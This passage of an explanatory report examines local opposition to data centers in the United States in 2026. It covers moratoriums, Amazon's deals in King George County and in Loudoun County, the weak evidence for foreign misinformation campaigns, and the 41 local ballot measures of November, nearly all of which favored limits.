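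Whether a year's pause is worthwhile depends partly on how the government uses it. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that moratoriums work only if officials spend the time gathering data and working with residents and companies. A county could use the pause to pass a noise ordinance, measure its spare water capacity and get the utility to estimate the effect on bills. If it does none of this, it will know no more when it faces the same application a year later.

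### Could the same data centers go somewhere else?

Data centers blocked in one county could often be built in another, since the United States has about 3,100 counties and some still want them. On 6 October, four days after Garman's essay, King George County, Virginia, announced a $6 billion agreement with Amazon for a campus on the site of a former coal power plant. However, the county may have had limited power to refuse. *King George reaches data center campus deal with Amazon* (Scott, 2026) quotes the county as recognizing that AWS has "vested rights" to the site, meaning a legal claim to build under existing rules or approvals.

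A company that moves a project from a site with a grid connection may have to wait years for a connection at the new site. Rejections also matter more where companies most want to build. Ohio is one of the four leading states for planned investment, and more than half of the local data center measures on November's ballots were there.

Each county can reasonably think that its own refusal won't affect the US lead in AI, because the company will build elsewhere. That would stop being true if nearly every county refused. This is the best version of Garman's argument, but it is better suited to persuading Congress or a state legislature than a county board, because the county that accepts a data center gets all of the noise.

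Garman doesn't explain why a loss might be irreparable. One possible reason is that companies use AI to help develop better AI, so a small lead could grow. But companies replace AI chips every few years, and most of the computing they use in 2032 will run on machines not yet built. A country that lost a year could catch up by building faster if it had the chips and the power. A moratorium of six months or a year is also easier to recover from than a permanent ban.

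### Do foreign governments spread misinformation about data centers?

Garman writes that there are "widespread reports" of countries spreading misinformation in the United States to slow construction. Such reports exist, and at least some of the activity seems to be real. In August the social network X described a suspected Chinese network of about 200,000 fake accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, including claims that data centers raise household electricity prices. Walker (2026) reports on the accounts in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, but also notes that polls showed opposition was already widespread.

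Those 200 accounts are 0.1% of the network. Foreign governments can also spread complaints that are true, and the one about prices has some basis. The independent monitor of the PJM grid found that data centers had added billions of dollars to what customers pay for capacity.

In September the fact-checking organization PolitiFact reviewed the main reports on Chinese influence and concluded that politicians had exaggerated its effect, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary. One report claimed that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, was under investigation for secretly taking Chinese and Russian money, but PolitiFact found no evidence of a formal investigation. Another, by Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, described Chinese propaganda outlets, nonprofit networks and foreign billionaires, but Lyman acknowledged that "there is an organic opposition to data centers".

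Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations told PolitiFact that "evidence of an attempt is not evidence of success". The blogger Andy Masley reached a similar view in August 2026 in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, which describes mostly ineffective bots, critical coverage in Chinese state media, and fringe American groups with money from a billionaire sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party. Masley accepts that such groups may have helped block data centers in one or two places. China therefore has some influence, but not enough to explain 843 groups in 49 states.

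Garman words his warning more carefully than Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned 40,000-acre data center in Box Elder County, Utah, and doesn't accuse any particular opponents of working for a foreign government. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) recounts that O'Leary called protest organizers proxies for China, later admitted to having "no evidence", and now faces a defamation lawsuit. The protesters had complained that officials pushed the project through without enough public consultation.

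Abbott, a Republican, said the Texas pause had nothing to do with China, according to Global Times' *Texas governor rejects X's claim of Chinese influence in US data-center debate* (2026). Global Times is Chinese state media and had an obvious interest in publishing that, but American reports also mention the concern about the grid.

Amazon has also explained the opposition more generously. In July its policy executive Shannon Kellogg said that calls for moratoriums often reflect "broader questions about affordability, growth, infrastructure, and the future", according to the Lexington Institute's transcript. A county board can ask who pays for a new substation without first tracing each objection to its source. At a public hearing, it can also ask speakers for their names and addresses.

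### How Amazon lost its bid for the Ashburn campus

Few counties have benefited more from data centers than Loudoun County, Virginia. Its roughly 233 data center buildings brought in about $1.2 billion in property tax in fiscal year 2026, according to *Amazon abandons $427 million GW campus data center plan* (Hong, 2026). Yet the county stopped Amazon from building four more on a former George Washington University campus in Ashburn.

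The university announced in February that it had sold the campus but didn't name the buyer. Its student newspaper identified Amazon as the buyer in March. *Amazon data center campus plan for Ashburn hits Loudoun opposition* (JoJack, 2026) reports that Amazon filed a plan for four two-story buildings at the end of July and sought "by-right" approval, which applies when the existing zoning already allows a project. That could have left the county with little room to refuse.

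The officials who objected weren't against data centers in general. In WTOP's *Loudoun County will fight to keep Amazon data center off just-sold GW*, Buddy Rizer, who heads the county's economic development office, called them a financial "godsend" but added that "we don't think data centers should be everywhere". He was frustrated that the county had spent four or five months seeking a meeting with the university about rumors of a sale. Juli Briskman, the supervisor for the area, wanted the land used for education, research or housing, and called the data centers "a profound loss for our community" in a statement that Roth quotes.

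On 20 October, 18 days after the Data Center Commitment, Amazon agreed to withdraw. It will give the county land and money for housing, and will seek to rezone the rest of the campus for mixed use, mainly housing. Potomac Local News reports that the new zoning would bar data centers even by special exception, which would make the agreement much harder to reverse than a moratorium. Phyllis Randall, who chairs the county board, expects the rezoning to take about a year.

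Amazon got an agreement in Loudoun by giving up the data centers, so the case doesn't show that a pledge can win consent. The county objected to the location, and a scholarship fund doesn't address that objection. The buildings would have added 800,000 square feet, only 1.4% of the data center space Loudoun already has, so losing them has almost no effect on national capacity.

The county doesn't seem to have lost Amazon's goodwill, either. Joshua Weissman, an AWS vice president, told Hong that Loudoun would be "a focus" of Built Together. Officials elsewhere can cite this if someone warns them that refusing one site will cost them the program's money. Loudoun has more bargaining power than most counties, though, because Amazon already has so much there.

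### The 41 ballot measures of 3 November

A month after Garman's essay, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They favored limits in 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

| What voters did | Measures |
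|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, for example on large data centers only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, public votes on projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected a rezoning, a new permitted use or terms for talks with a developer | 6 |
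| Rejected a review requirement | 1 |

These places weren't a random sample of the country, because measures often reach the ballot after opponents collect signatures, which they are more likely to do where a project has already made people angry. But that doesn't fully explain the results, because voters also rejected all 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. Six earlier local votes in 2026 had also gone against data centers.

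Some of the bans apply to the kind of data center that AI needs. Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A small data center for local businesses could still open there, but a large AI campus could not. If many places with good grid connections passed the same rule, Garman's warning would be much more plausible.

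The reasons voters gave were mostly local. Trapnell lists water and electricity demand, land use, noise, and pressure on grids and utilities. Betz (2026) adds local control in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune, said the cost of utility improvements "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility". Amazon's promise to pay its own costs addresses that complaint directly.

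The votes can't show how well Amazon's pledges work, because the measures were about land use and limits on development, and residents had only a month to hear about the pledges, let alone see results. Polls suggest that some people become less opposed when a company promises to pay its share. But the Data Center Commitment covers only Amazon. A voter who trusted Amazon completely could still want a town-wide ban, because the next application might come from a company that has promised nothing.

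Some places chose conditions instead of a ban. Perry, Ohio, will require hyperscale developers that seek certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. Grove City, also in Ohio, will require a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. It will also set enforceable standards for such a development's effects on the community. An average Amazon campus would probably stay well under the water limit, but almost any AI campus would exceed 20 megawatts, so Amazon could build one there only with voters' approval.
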